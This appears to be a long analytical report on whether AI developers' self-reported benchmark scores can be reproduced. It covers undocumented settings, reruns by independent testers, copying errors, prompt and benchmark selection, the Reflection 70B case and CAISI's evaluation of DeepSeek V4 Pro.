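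Developers sometimes have to copy a rival's score, for example when the rival's model is not available to outsiders. Readers then cannot tell whether a gap comes from the models or from the tests. Z.ai's and Moonshot's cards give conflicting scores for Claude Opus 4.8, which shows how much can depend on the choice of source. Rerunning every model avoids this problem, but developers know how to get the best from their own model and may put less effort into the others.

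### One training run

A developer can train a model again from the same materials with a different random seed, which changes such things as the order of the training examples, and see whether the new model performs as well. Testing the original model many times does not show this.

Almost no developers publish results from more than one training run. In Türkoğlu's sample, four of the 40 reports covered more than one run or gave the spread across runs, and all four dated from before 2024. Cost is an obvious reason for the largest models, since a second run could double the bill. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but Choi and colleagues found results from more than one run in only three of the 198 cards in their random group (1.5%) and in none of the 98 in their top group. No card in either group included a failure rate for training.

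Choi and colleagues also ran an experiment to show why this matters. They fine-tuned nine models to detect made-up answers to questions, using four amounts of training data, and repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. About one run in five fell below the level the researchers had set as acceptable, and several did little better than guessing. The average fell between these two groups, and hardly any run scored near it.

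This makes little difference to someone who downloads the finished model, because the score was measured on that particular set of parameters. It matters much more to a hospital that follows the published instructions to train a version on its own records, because its training run may fail. Two of the cards mentioned that the released model was the best of three runs, which gave their readers some warning.

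Türkoğlu also found that only two of the 40 reports described the mix of training data well enough for someone else to assemble it, while 29 gave the number of training tokens and 12 gave the amount of computation. Without knowing what was in the data, an outsider can't search it for test questions. The count of two is uncertain, however, for reasons given below.

### Checking claims one at a time

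Two papers at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, analyzed individual claims instead of whole documents. A claim might have plenty of supporting detail or none, whatever the overall quality of the card.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from Stanford's HELM project. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% were well supported, 41.8% were in between and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

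Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information published with it. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers against six criteria and judged 21% to be directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the evaluation required.

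Developers can fix ambiguous wording or an incompletely described procedure with better documentation. Lack of access is harder to fix, because outsiders can't repeat a test that depends on private questions or an internal scaffold, however well it is described.

Both samples are small enough for chance to matter. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly what one gets by treating the 412 claims as independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a developer who supports one claim properly will probably support the next, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger. Chaudhury's 21% is about 13 of 61 claims, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 13% to 33% even if the claims are independent. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept.

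Mahule's overall figure also combines developers' cards with HELM reports, which come from an independent tester, so it is not a success rate for self-reported claims alone.

Mahule's result for safety is compatible with that of Reuel and colleagues, who found that safety benchmarks were the least likely to have results from the developer alone. Independent testers can cover these benchmarks well and still leave many of a card's safety claims without support, because some of those claims are not benchmark scores. A developer might write, for example, that it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and nobody could confirm this by running a public test.

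### From undocumented to unreliable

The surveys don't establish that most published scores are unreliable. A missing setting makes a score harder to check, but the score may still be accurate. For example, GLM-5.2 would have scored 91.2 even if Z.ai had left the temperature out of its card.

Some missing settings make a result harder to reproduce than others. When Epoch AI changed the prompt and temperature, gpt-oss's scores showed no clear difference, whereas Verma's tightest limits on output length greatly lowered Qwen3-8B's score. Evaluation Cards nevertheless gives temperature and output length equal weight in its flag. Outsiders may not even need to be told the temperature for OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models, because the companies' services fix it.

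A score can be wrong even when the documentation is excellent, because documentation describes the test that the developer meant to run. For example, when NVIDIA's interrupted jobs accidentally gave some questions extra attempts, a model card could have listed every setting correctly and still reported the resulting score.

A sensible buyer would give less weight to a score published without its settings, but would not assume that it was false. If an outsider gets 85 instead of the reported 91, the developer can reply that the outsider used the wrong prompt or too short a limit. Because nobody can refute the original score, the developer risks less by publishing a doubtful one.

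None of these surveys examines whether developers who document their tests badly also run them badly, though this is plausible. The automatically generated cards that Choi and colleagues found are a reason for caution, because the quality of those cards reflects the software more than the person who used it.

#### Whose standards

The size of the reported gap also depends on standards that the researchers chose themselves. The clearest example is another figure from Reuel and colleagues, who scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 items and found a median of 10.7%, or three items. Most of the items come from separate descriptions of benchmarks, which another project generates with a language model, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description averaged 93% and the rest 11%. Since two thirds of all the benchmarks had no description,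 the median fell among them. The 10.7% therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks the other project had covered, and is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks' creators had documented them.

The scorecard in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, gives 25% of its marks for safety evaluation and 20% for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. It also gives marks for naming the hardware and the release date, but none for ordinary benchmark scores or the settings behind them. A developer could therefore do very well on it while leaving out everything an outsider needs to repeat a GPQA test. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%.

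Researchers can reasonably disagree about Türkoğlu's choice of five measurable items. They include controlled tests of each new design feature, which are important to someone developing the next model but of little use to someone choosing between existing ones. No report in the sample met more than three of the five, and 24 met none. He points out that these counts don't measure the models' quality.

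#### AI models as coders

AI models did much of the reading, which adds another source of error. In Türkoğlu's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each coded all 40 reports, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. Each model had to support its answers with quotations, and a script confirmed that the quotations were in the reports. The script could not confirm that a model had interpreted them correctly, and no human has yet checked the coding.

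Türkoğlu measured agreement between the first two models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was a respectable 0.77 for whether developers had rerun rival models, 0.73 for copied scores and 0.75 for third-party evaluation. It was only 0.30 for whether a report fully described its training data, so the count of two reports is shaky. The coding gives Ai2's original OLMo report no credit for describing its data. Even if that is correct, the information was available elsewhere, because Ai2 releases its training data.

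Agreement between two language models is also limited evidence, because both can misread a passage in the same way. The same caution applies to the 50 scores from Mamirov and colleagues, who relied on a majority vote of three models. Reuel and colleagues used a small Claude model to sort benchmarks into subjects by name alone. People then looked through the results and corrected errors. For example, the model had filed JudgeBench, which tests how well language models judge answers, under law. The low share of developer-only results on safety benchmarks depends on this sorting.

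Researchers with different samples and methods keep finding that the documents omit important details, and people could confirm many of the examples by hand in an afternoon, so these weaknesses don't suggest that the documents are complete. The weaknesses do mean that figures like 96.5% or 21% are poor estimates of how many scores are wrong.

#### What would settle it

The missing evidence is a comparison between well-documented and poorly documented scores. Evaluation Cards has results from both developers and outsiders for 180 combinations, but it can't currently provide this comparison because the developers' settings are blank throughout, which leaves no well-documented group.

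To test directly whether missing settings make scores harder to reproduce, researchers could take a random sample of self-reported scores for open-weight models and record which settings each developer gave in the model card, technical report or linked code. An independent team would then rerun every test with the developer's settings, using the harness's defaults for any that were missing. To distinguish a 20% rate of failed reproductions from a 40% rate, the team would need about 80 scores with reported settings and 80 with missing settings, assuming 80% power and a 5% significance level. Rerunning that many would be affordable for multiple-choice tests, but much less so for agent tests.

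A clear difference between the groups could mean either that the poorly documented scores are wrong or that the team guessed the missing settings wrongly. To find out which, the team would have to ask the developers for those settings and rerun the failed tests. If the scores then matched, better documentation would have been enough to reproduce them. If the new scores were still lower, or if the developers could not say what settings they had used, the team would have good reason to distrust undocumented scores in general.

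## Whether the numbers hold when someone else runs the test

Suppose a developer reports 90% on GPQA Diamond and an outsider who runs the same test gets 87%. One of them may have made a mistake, but both scores may be correct, because a model that samples its answers rarely gets the same score twice.

### What chance can explain

The standard error of an accuracy score is the typical distance between the score and its long-run value. For a single run of GPQA Diamond at 90%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives about 2.1 percentage points.

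If two people each measure a score with that error, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 3 points. By the usual 95% standard, the scores would have to differ by about 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a drop from 90 to 87 is well within what chance could produce.

The calculation is too lenient for a rerun, however. The formula covers the luck of which questions end up on the test, and someone who reruns GPQA Diamond uses the same 198 questions. Only the randomness in the model's answers remains. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right, the variance of a single run's score is

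(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to this sum. For a given average score, the sum is largest when the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly, and it matches the simple formula only in that case. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so reruns should agree more closely than the formula implies. Averaging k runs also divides the variance by k.

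Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, repeated the tests enough times to check this. They tested four of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Under identical settings, the smallest of the four scored 34.3% on GPQA Diamond in one run and 47.0% in another. The standard deviation across its runs was about 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 from the simple formula. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it scored 20.0% in one run and 43.3% in another.

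Averages were far steadier than single runs. When Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 runs and then repeated the process, the two averages differed by less than half a point in ten of twelve comparisons and never by more than 1.4 points. An outsider who averages 64 runs can therefore detect a discrepancy of two or three points that a single run would miss.

Chance is especially troublesome when comparing the best models, because many of their scores are close to 100%. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) split each model's saved answers to three mathematics competitions into halves. In 32 comparisons, two models both scored at least 95% on the first half and differed by one correct answer, or 0.56 points. Their order reversed on the second half in eight of those comparisons. Some pairs appear more than once, so the one-in-four rate is rough, but a lead of half a point at that level may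 well disappear in a rerun.

### Reruns of developers' scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, reran the test behind Z.ai's 91.2 and reported the result in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It measured 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.0 points, but did not publish its AIME 2026 score.

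The match rules out a large exaggeration, but not a small one. CAISI lists GPQA Diamond scores for five models, and each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198 (181 for GLM-5.2), so CAISI presumably ran the test once per model. If Z.ai had added two points to its true score, a single run would probably not have revealed it.

CAISI reran the two tests to check its own setup for faults and to make sure that the compressed format had not weakened the model, rather than to audit Z.ai's results. If its scores had been lower, it would presumably have looked for a mistake on its own side and tried again. That makes a match somewhat more likely than in a blind test, although debugging would not raise a much weaker model's score to 91%. The result also suggests that it hardly matters which form of the model Z.ai tested, a detail missing from the card.

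The same table also covers Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 93.6 on Z.ai's card and 91.0 on Moonshot's. CAISI measured 90.9%, which is close to Moonshot's figure but also consistent with Z.ai's, given the standard error of 2.0 points. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are roughly tied in CAISI's results.

A developer's published scores can be accurate even when its broader claim about a model is not. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. Z.ai's published coding scores may all still be accurate, because PortBench was a new test rather than an attempt to reproduce them.

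Zhu and colleagues offer a second comparison. They set DeepSeek's official scores beside their own averages of 64 runs:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model | AIME 2024, official | AIME 2024, rerun | GPQA Diamond, official | GPQA Diamond, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 55.5 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| 14B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| 32B | 72.6 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 67.4 |

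The AIME scores differ by about as much as chance would produce. On GPQA Diamond, the independent testers scored all four models 2.2 to 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek did, which is far too much to be chance in averages of 64 runs. This is probably because their standard setup always listed the correct answer as option A. Scores fell when they moved it to B, C or D, and most of their changes to the options shifted scores by more than 5 points. Some public harnesses put the correct answer first by default. The independent scores were probably the inflated ones in this case, so reruns deserve as much scrutiny as the scores they check.

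Claims of improvement have held up less well. Many developers have reported gains from training the DeepSeek models further, but Zhu and colleagues found those results hard to reproduce even with the developers' own evaluation code. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that much of the apparent progress on mathematics benchmarks is unstable and often impossible to reproduce. It also finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, brought modest gains at best, while fine-tuning on worked examples improved models of various sizes on a wide range of benchmarks.

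Improvements are more fragile than scores because an error of 3 points can wipe out a claimed gain of 3 points, but makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether a model scores around 70% or around 40%. On AIME 2024, a single question is worth 3.3 points.

### Disagreement across the public record

These reruns cover only a few models. Reuel and colleagues made a broader but cruder comparison by checking how often different parties in their Evaluation Cards database gave scores more than 5% apart. They report two rates, 7.2% and 51.9%.

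The lower rate is a share of all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, of which the database has only about 900. A pair is included even if one party reported accuracy on the whole test and the other reported a different measure on part of it. Such results presumably cannot be compared, so the pair adds to the total but can never count as a disagreement.

The higher rate covers only the 181 groups in which at least two organisations reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of these, the scores were more than 5% apart. This rate is more useful to readers because it comes closer to showing how often two organisations disagree when they appear to have measured the same thing.

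This does not mean that half of all developers' scores are wrong. Both organisations in a group may be third parties, and Reuel and colleagues do not report whose score was higher. The groups also come from the small part of the database where results overlap, which is unlikely to be typical of the hub.

The 5% threshold, which Reuel and colleagues apply to every benchmark, also ignores sampling variance, as they acknowledge. For the smallest DeepSeek model, single runs on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so two runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points over half the time. On GPQA Diamond, this would happen about a quarter of the time. If each score were averaged over 64 runs, it would almost never happen. It would be fairer to flag gaps that are large relative to their standard error, but calculating that requires the number of questions and runs behind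 each score, and developers and leaderboards often leave out the number of runs.

Gaps between reported and reproduced scores that are too large to be chance can come from copying errors, different settings, favourable settings or fabrication. The cause matters because a copying error just needs correcting, but an invented score is a reason to distrust everything else the developer has published.

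### Copying errors

A developer can measure a score correctly but publish the wrong number, or someone else can copy it incorrectly. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon faced this risk when they collected published scores for six rival models in *Rufus-Air*, the report on their own model. They give the example of Sarvam's model card, which lists an AIME 2025 score as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row labelled as using tools but doesn't explain which number is the score without tools. They took 88.3 to be the score without tools, but another reader might copy 96.7 into a comparison table.

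Lin and Lin corrected the denominators of some AIME and WritingBench scores while compiling 5,371 developer-reported results. A wrong denominator can turn a score of 45 out of 50 into 45 out of 100. They used language models to help extract the records, so some of the mistakes may be theirs rather than the developers'. Nobody seems to have measured how common such errors are in model cards.

Copying also spreads any error in the original, and Türkoğlu found that developers often copy their rivals' scores. It can also make one measurement look like two. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in early September 2026. Meta listed 68.3% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while Anthropic and Google both listed 75.4%. Google had taken its figure from Anthropic's announcement,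 so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

Copying errors are the easiest of the four causes to confirm if the developer kept the test output. Anyone with that output can recount the correct answers and compare the total with the published score.

### Different settings

Most of the large gaps with a known cause come from settings. Zhu and colleagues changed one setting at a time on the DeepSeek models, mostly comparing averages of 64 runs:

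| What changed | Effect on the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same test again) | 0 to 1.4 |
| Version of the AIME questions | Up to 3.9 |
| Instruction placed before the question instead of after it | Under 2 |
| Order of the GPQA Diamond options, or position of the correct one | Mostly above 5 |
| Model split across two processors instead of running on one | Under 2 |

Some versions of AIME include code that describes each diagram and others leave the diagrams out, and the models usually did better with the full description. Two developers could test the same model on "AIME 2024" and report scores almost 4 points apart because they had downloaded the questions from different places.

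Changing the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, affected the results more than simply repeating the test did. With a favourable seed, some smaller models matched or beat larger ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend using a new random seed for each answer and reporting a confidence interval instead of the best result.

Prompts can matter as much as the order of options. For its three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai's model card that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% with this prompt, and 5–10% lower without it. An outsider who missed the prompt might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its results. CAISI could use the prompt because Z.ai had published it, which is a good argument for documentation. Epoch AI saw no such effect with gpt-oss,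 so the importance of the prompt evidently depends on the model and the test.

Agent tests have many more settings, and Chang and colleagues found the largest effect in one of these tests, Tau2-Bench. The model under test acts as a customer service agent for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. A second language model, chosen by whoever runs the test, plays the customer. The researchers tried three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the customer and kept the tasks, tools, judge and agent's sampling settings the same. On the retail tasks, GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% with Sonnet 4, 74.8% with Sonnet 4.5 and 80.7% with Sonnet 5, a range of 23.7 points.

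Agents scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and domain when Sonnet 5 played the customer, perhaps because a more capable customer gives clearer answers and makes fewer mistakes that the agent cannot recover from. But a newer customer model does not always raise scores, since agents scored lower with Sonnet 4.5 than with the older Sonnet 4 on every telecom test.

Changing the model that played the customer sometimes changed the ranking too. In retail, INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air by 11.4 points when Sonnet 4 played the customer and lost to it by 5.0 when Sonnet 5 did. In telecom, all four models kept the same order throughout. Readers often cannot check which model a developer used as the customer. Artificial Analysis uses a Qwen model, according to Chang and colleagues, but NVIDIA and the developer of Solar Open do not name the one they used in their reports.

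A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Chang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored 58.29% on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, in an NVIDIA report but 45.34% on the leaderboard run by the benchmark's owner. The owner changed the judge and 54 questions in February 2026. The leaderboard score comes from the revised test, which may explain much of the gap.

Marie found that Anthropic and Meta published very different scores for the same models on AutomationBench, an agent benchmark. Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta, a competitor, listed it at 50.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's. Self-interest can hardly explain why Meta's table has the higher scores for its competitors' models. Marie suspects that the companies used different versions of the benchmark, or different harnesses, tools,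 budgets or scoring rules. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's.

Independent testers' scores also depend on how they run the test. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to its system prompt, scaffold and limit on tokens per task. Comparing its 75.3% with a developer's higher score would therefore reveal little about the developer's honesty.

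Differences in settings are common in developers' own reports. Lin and Lin found unresolved ones in 38 of the 148 benchmarks they compiled, which contained 1,750 of the 5,371 scores, or about a third. They checked only settings such as the benchmark's version, language and scoring level, so prompts, harnesses and output limits could still differ among the other two thirds of the scores.

### Favourable settings

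Innocent differences in settings should favour the developer only about half the time, so a consistent tilt towards the developer calls for another explanation.

The most direct evidence of bias concerns embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of them accept a short instruction, or prompt, along with the text. The software behind the main leaderboards uses a single prompt per task, and developers may supply their own. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) asked how typical the results from those single prompts are.

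Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models write prompts for 11 tasks, such as sorting film reviews or retrieving documents. They checked that the prompts were coherent and relevant and removed near-duplicates, which left between 38 and 45 per task. They then ran six open-weight models with every prompt and compared the spread of results with the published scores. If developers had used typical prompts, the published score would beat the median result about half the time. For most of the models, published scores tended to lie above the median.

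On several tasks, though, the published scores of the BGE models, a family of English-language embedding models, were near the bottom of the range of scores from different prompts, or well below it. Their developers had evidently not searched hard for a good prompt on those tasks. The BGE models were also the most sensitive to wording. The standard deviation across prompts was typically 2–6% of the average score, but it reached 30–45% for some BGE models on some tasks.

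Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimate that trying even a few prompts for a task can raise a model's score by up to 10 percentage points. When the largest BGE model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. If a developer could also give every rival its worst prompts, any of the six models could come first, including the one that normally came last. No public leaderboard gives a developer that much control over the prompts, but a company that tests its rivals for its own announcement has close to that much.

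Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that none of this has to be deliberate, since a developer may publish the score from the prompt that worked best during development. A more innocent possibility is that the developer trained the model with a particular style of instruction. Using that style in the test is then reasonable, and customers who copy it will get the same benefit. In that case, a score above the median describes the model as its developer intended people to use it, but it would still mislead customers who write their own prompts.

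The study covers only six small embedding models, and its results may not apply to large language models. The evidence on those is mixed. CAISI confirmed Z.ai's GPQA Diamond score, while outsiders who reran that benchmark for DeepSeek got higher scores than DeepSeek's official ones. The subtitle of the paper by Zhu and colleagues refers to "strategic overclaiming", but their experiments show only how far a developer could raise a score by choosing the settings, not that any developer chose them for that purpose.

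Marie describes a subtler way a comparison table can favour the company that publishes it. The company may test its new model with the latest harness, the highest effort level and a careful search for good settings, but take its rivals' scores from older or less thorough tests. Even if every number is accurate and reproducible, the new model's lead may partly come from these differences in testing.

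### Fabrication

Fabrication means knowingly publishing a score that no test produced. The best-known suspected case is Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, the head of a small company called HyperWrite, released it on Hugging Face in September 2024 and called it the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis and others ran the uploaded files and got much lower scores than he had announced. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered some testers access to a version on a private server. That version scored higher, but users then found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

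Shumer apologised for announcing the model too early. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, later published an investigation. He denied that the server had ever used Claude and reported that a bug in the scoring code had inflated two mathematics results. Many people remained unconvinced. Releasing the model openly let outsiders discredit the scores within days, but the files did not enable them to prove that anyone had made up a score.

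Proof of fabrication is rare. The comparisons by CAISI, Zhu and colleagues, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found no proven case. But they mostly covered well-known models, whose developers run a high risk of being caught if they invent a score. Hardly anyone reruns the tests reported on the model card of an obscure fine-tuned model, so the lack of proven cases among such models mainly reflects the lack of checks.

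Fabrication is also hard to prove because a failed rerun fits the other explanations too. A saved record of the model's answers would be much better evidence. If the recorded answers add up to a different score from the published one, the likely cause is a copying error. If they add up to the published score but nobody can get similar answers from the model, the developer may have tested something else. A developer who has no record may have been careless or dishonest, and outsiders cannot tell which.

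### How to find out which way the errors lean

Much of the data for a better answer already exists. Lin and Lin matched 824 Artificial Analysis measurements, across 13 benchmarks, with the developer's own score for the same model and benchmark. They used the pairs to study how to weight benchmarks in a ranking. Someone could instead use them to check whether developers report higher scores, by subtracting the Artificial Analysis score from the developer's in each pair and averaging the differences.

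An average advantage of even one point for developers would show up clearly. If the differences had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 824 independent pairs would have a standard error of 5/√824, or about 0.17 points. The pairs are not independent, since the same model appears on several benchmarks, but even twice that standard error would be only about 0.35 points.

An average gap near zero would suggest that different settings are the main problem and that developers have little to gain from them overall. A clear advantage for developers would be harder to interpret, because Artificial Analysis uses its own harness for every model and may miss the settings under which each performs best. Researchers would need to rerun the tests on a random sample of the pairs with large gaps, using each developer's exact settings and enough runs to bring the standard error below half a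 point. Gaps that disappeared would be due to settings. Researchers would have to ask for the saved answers to investigate the gaps that remained.

The 824 pairs would still provide little evidence about most of the hub, because Artificial Analysis chooses which models to test and tends to pick prominent ones. To estimate how often small developers' scores fail to replicate, someone would need to take a random sample of model cards and pay to rerun their tests.

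## Which results developers choose to report

A model card can mislead even if every score in it is reproducible, because the developer chooses which scores to include. Suppose two models score equally well on average, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the ten results that compare best with the other model's, its model will appear to lead by about 2.3 points on average. Outsiders who rerun those ten benchmarks will find the same lead.

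Developers often have good reasons to leave a test out. It may cost too much to run, nearly every model may already pass it, or its owner may not let developers use it. A short list of results is therefore weak evidence of cherry-picking. Measuring how much the choice of tests matters requires testing the same model on benchmarks that the developer didn't choose.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

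The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on April 24, 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with five rivals on 22 tests. CAISI (2026) then ran nine benchmarks of its own. CAISI took DeepSeek's results to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI states that it committed to the suite beforehand and did not pick benchmarks by their results.

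| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Public questions? | In DeepSeek's comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, estimated | 46% | 71% | Yes | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% | No | No |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% | Yes | No |
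| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% | No, but some outsiders may have seen them | No |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | Yes | No |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | Yes | No |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | Yes | No |
| Combined ability, in points | 800 | 999 | 1260 | | |

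The last row comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. CAISI gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts the abilities to points.

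Under the formula, a model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so the ratio is the same for every task. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gap multiplies the odds by about three. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task are about three times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus should solve it about 75% of the time.

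The same ratio looks smaller in an ordinary benchmark score. If V4 Pro solved half of a test's tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, it would average 50%. A model with three times the odds of solving each task would solve the two halves 25% and 96% of the time, and average 61%.

### Three tests behind the gap

CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, and CAISI later reported 90.4%. So DeepSeek had not exaggerated that score, and most of the difference between two months and eight must come from the choice of tests.

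Different test settings may explain some of the rest. SWE-bench Verified is the only other benchmark in both sets. DeepSeek's table shows V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 almost tied, at 80.6% and 80.8%, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. DeepSeek used its own internal framework, with up to 500 steps per task. CAISI used a standard agent with a fixed token budget, which may have suited V4 Pro less well. But the 5-point gap CAISI measured, on about 500 problems, could also be mostly chance.

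In the rest of CAISI's table, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 score about the same on the three mathematics tests, the two science tests and SWE-bench Verified, averaging 87.8% and 87.2%. V4 Pro does much worse than Opus on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, averaging 40.7% to Opus's 56.3%. Those three tests make up half of the combined score because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking test in this evaluation and ARC-AGI-2 the only abstract reasoning test, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench was one of two software tests, so it counts for a tenth.

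Deliberate cherry-picking by DeepSeek is less likely than the headline suggests. DeepSeek's comparison omitted seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks, but V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of those seven. DeepSeek could not have hidden a PortBench score, because CAISI has never released PortBench. DeepSeek also published many unfavorable results. V4 Pro came first on only three of the 22 tests and last on one, Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, DeepSeek reported 67.9 in its table, although the model scored about 72 on a corrected subset.

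DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the best models by three to six months on reasoning, and wrote that in internal tests of agent work the model approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from the benchmark table; DeepSeek did not claim it. A buyer who looked only at that table might well have inferred the same.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

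CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and DeepSeek competes with American companies. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion has some basis. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI also called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

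The more technical objections come from Florian Brand in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). He traces the large gap to the same three tests and finds a problem with each. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its ability model. Nobody else can check PortBench. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the scores across tasks, which the official leaderboard does not do.

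The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-2 probably matters least. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the official scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's scores for both are about six points lower, so its method did not disadvantage only the Chinese model. The objection to PortBench is stronger. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but even a good one wouldn't let DeepSeek or anyone else rerun the test.

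Brand also thinks that CAISI's simple agent setup understates what models can do. Developers train models to work inside full coding programs such as Claude Code, whereas CAISI gave them basic tools and a limited budget. He notes that low scores on tests like PortBench suggest models can't yet move a program from one language to another, although developers had recently ported Bun, a large software project, changing a million lines of code. This objection applies to every model in the table, so it would explain V4 Pro's deficit only if the simple setup hurt V4 Pro more than its rivals. Brand's co-author, Nathan Lambert, also finds the benchmarks imperfect but believes the lead of closed models is larger than Brand thinks.

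DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly. Other testers provide a partial check on CAISI's result, and most find a smaller gap. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The Decoder cites the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly steady, while CAISI found that it widened.

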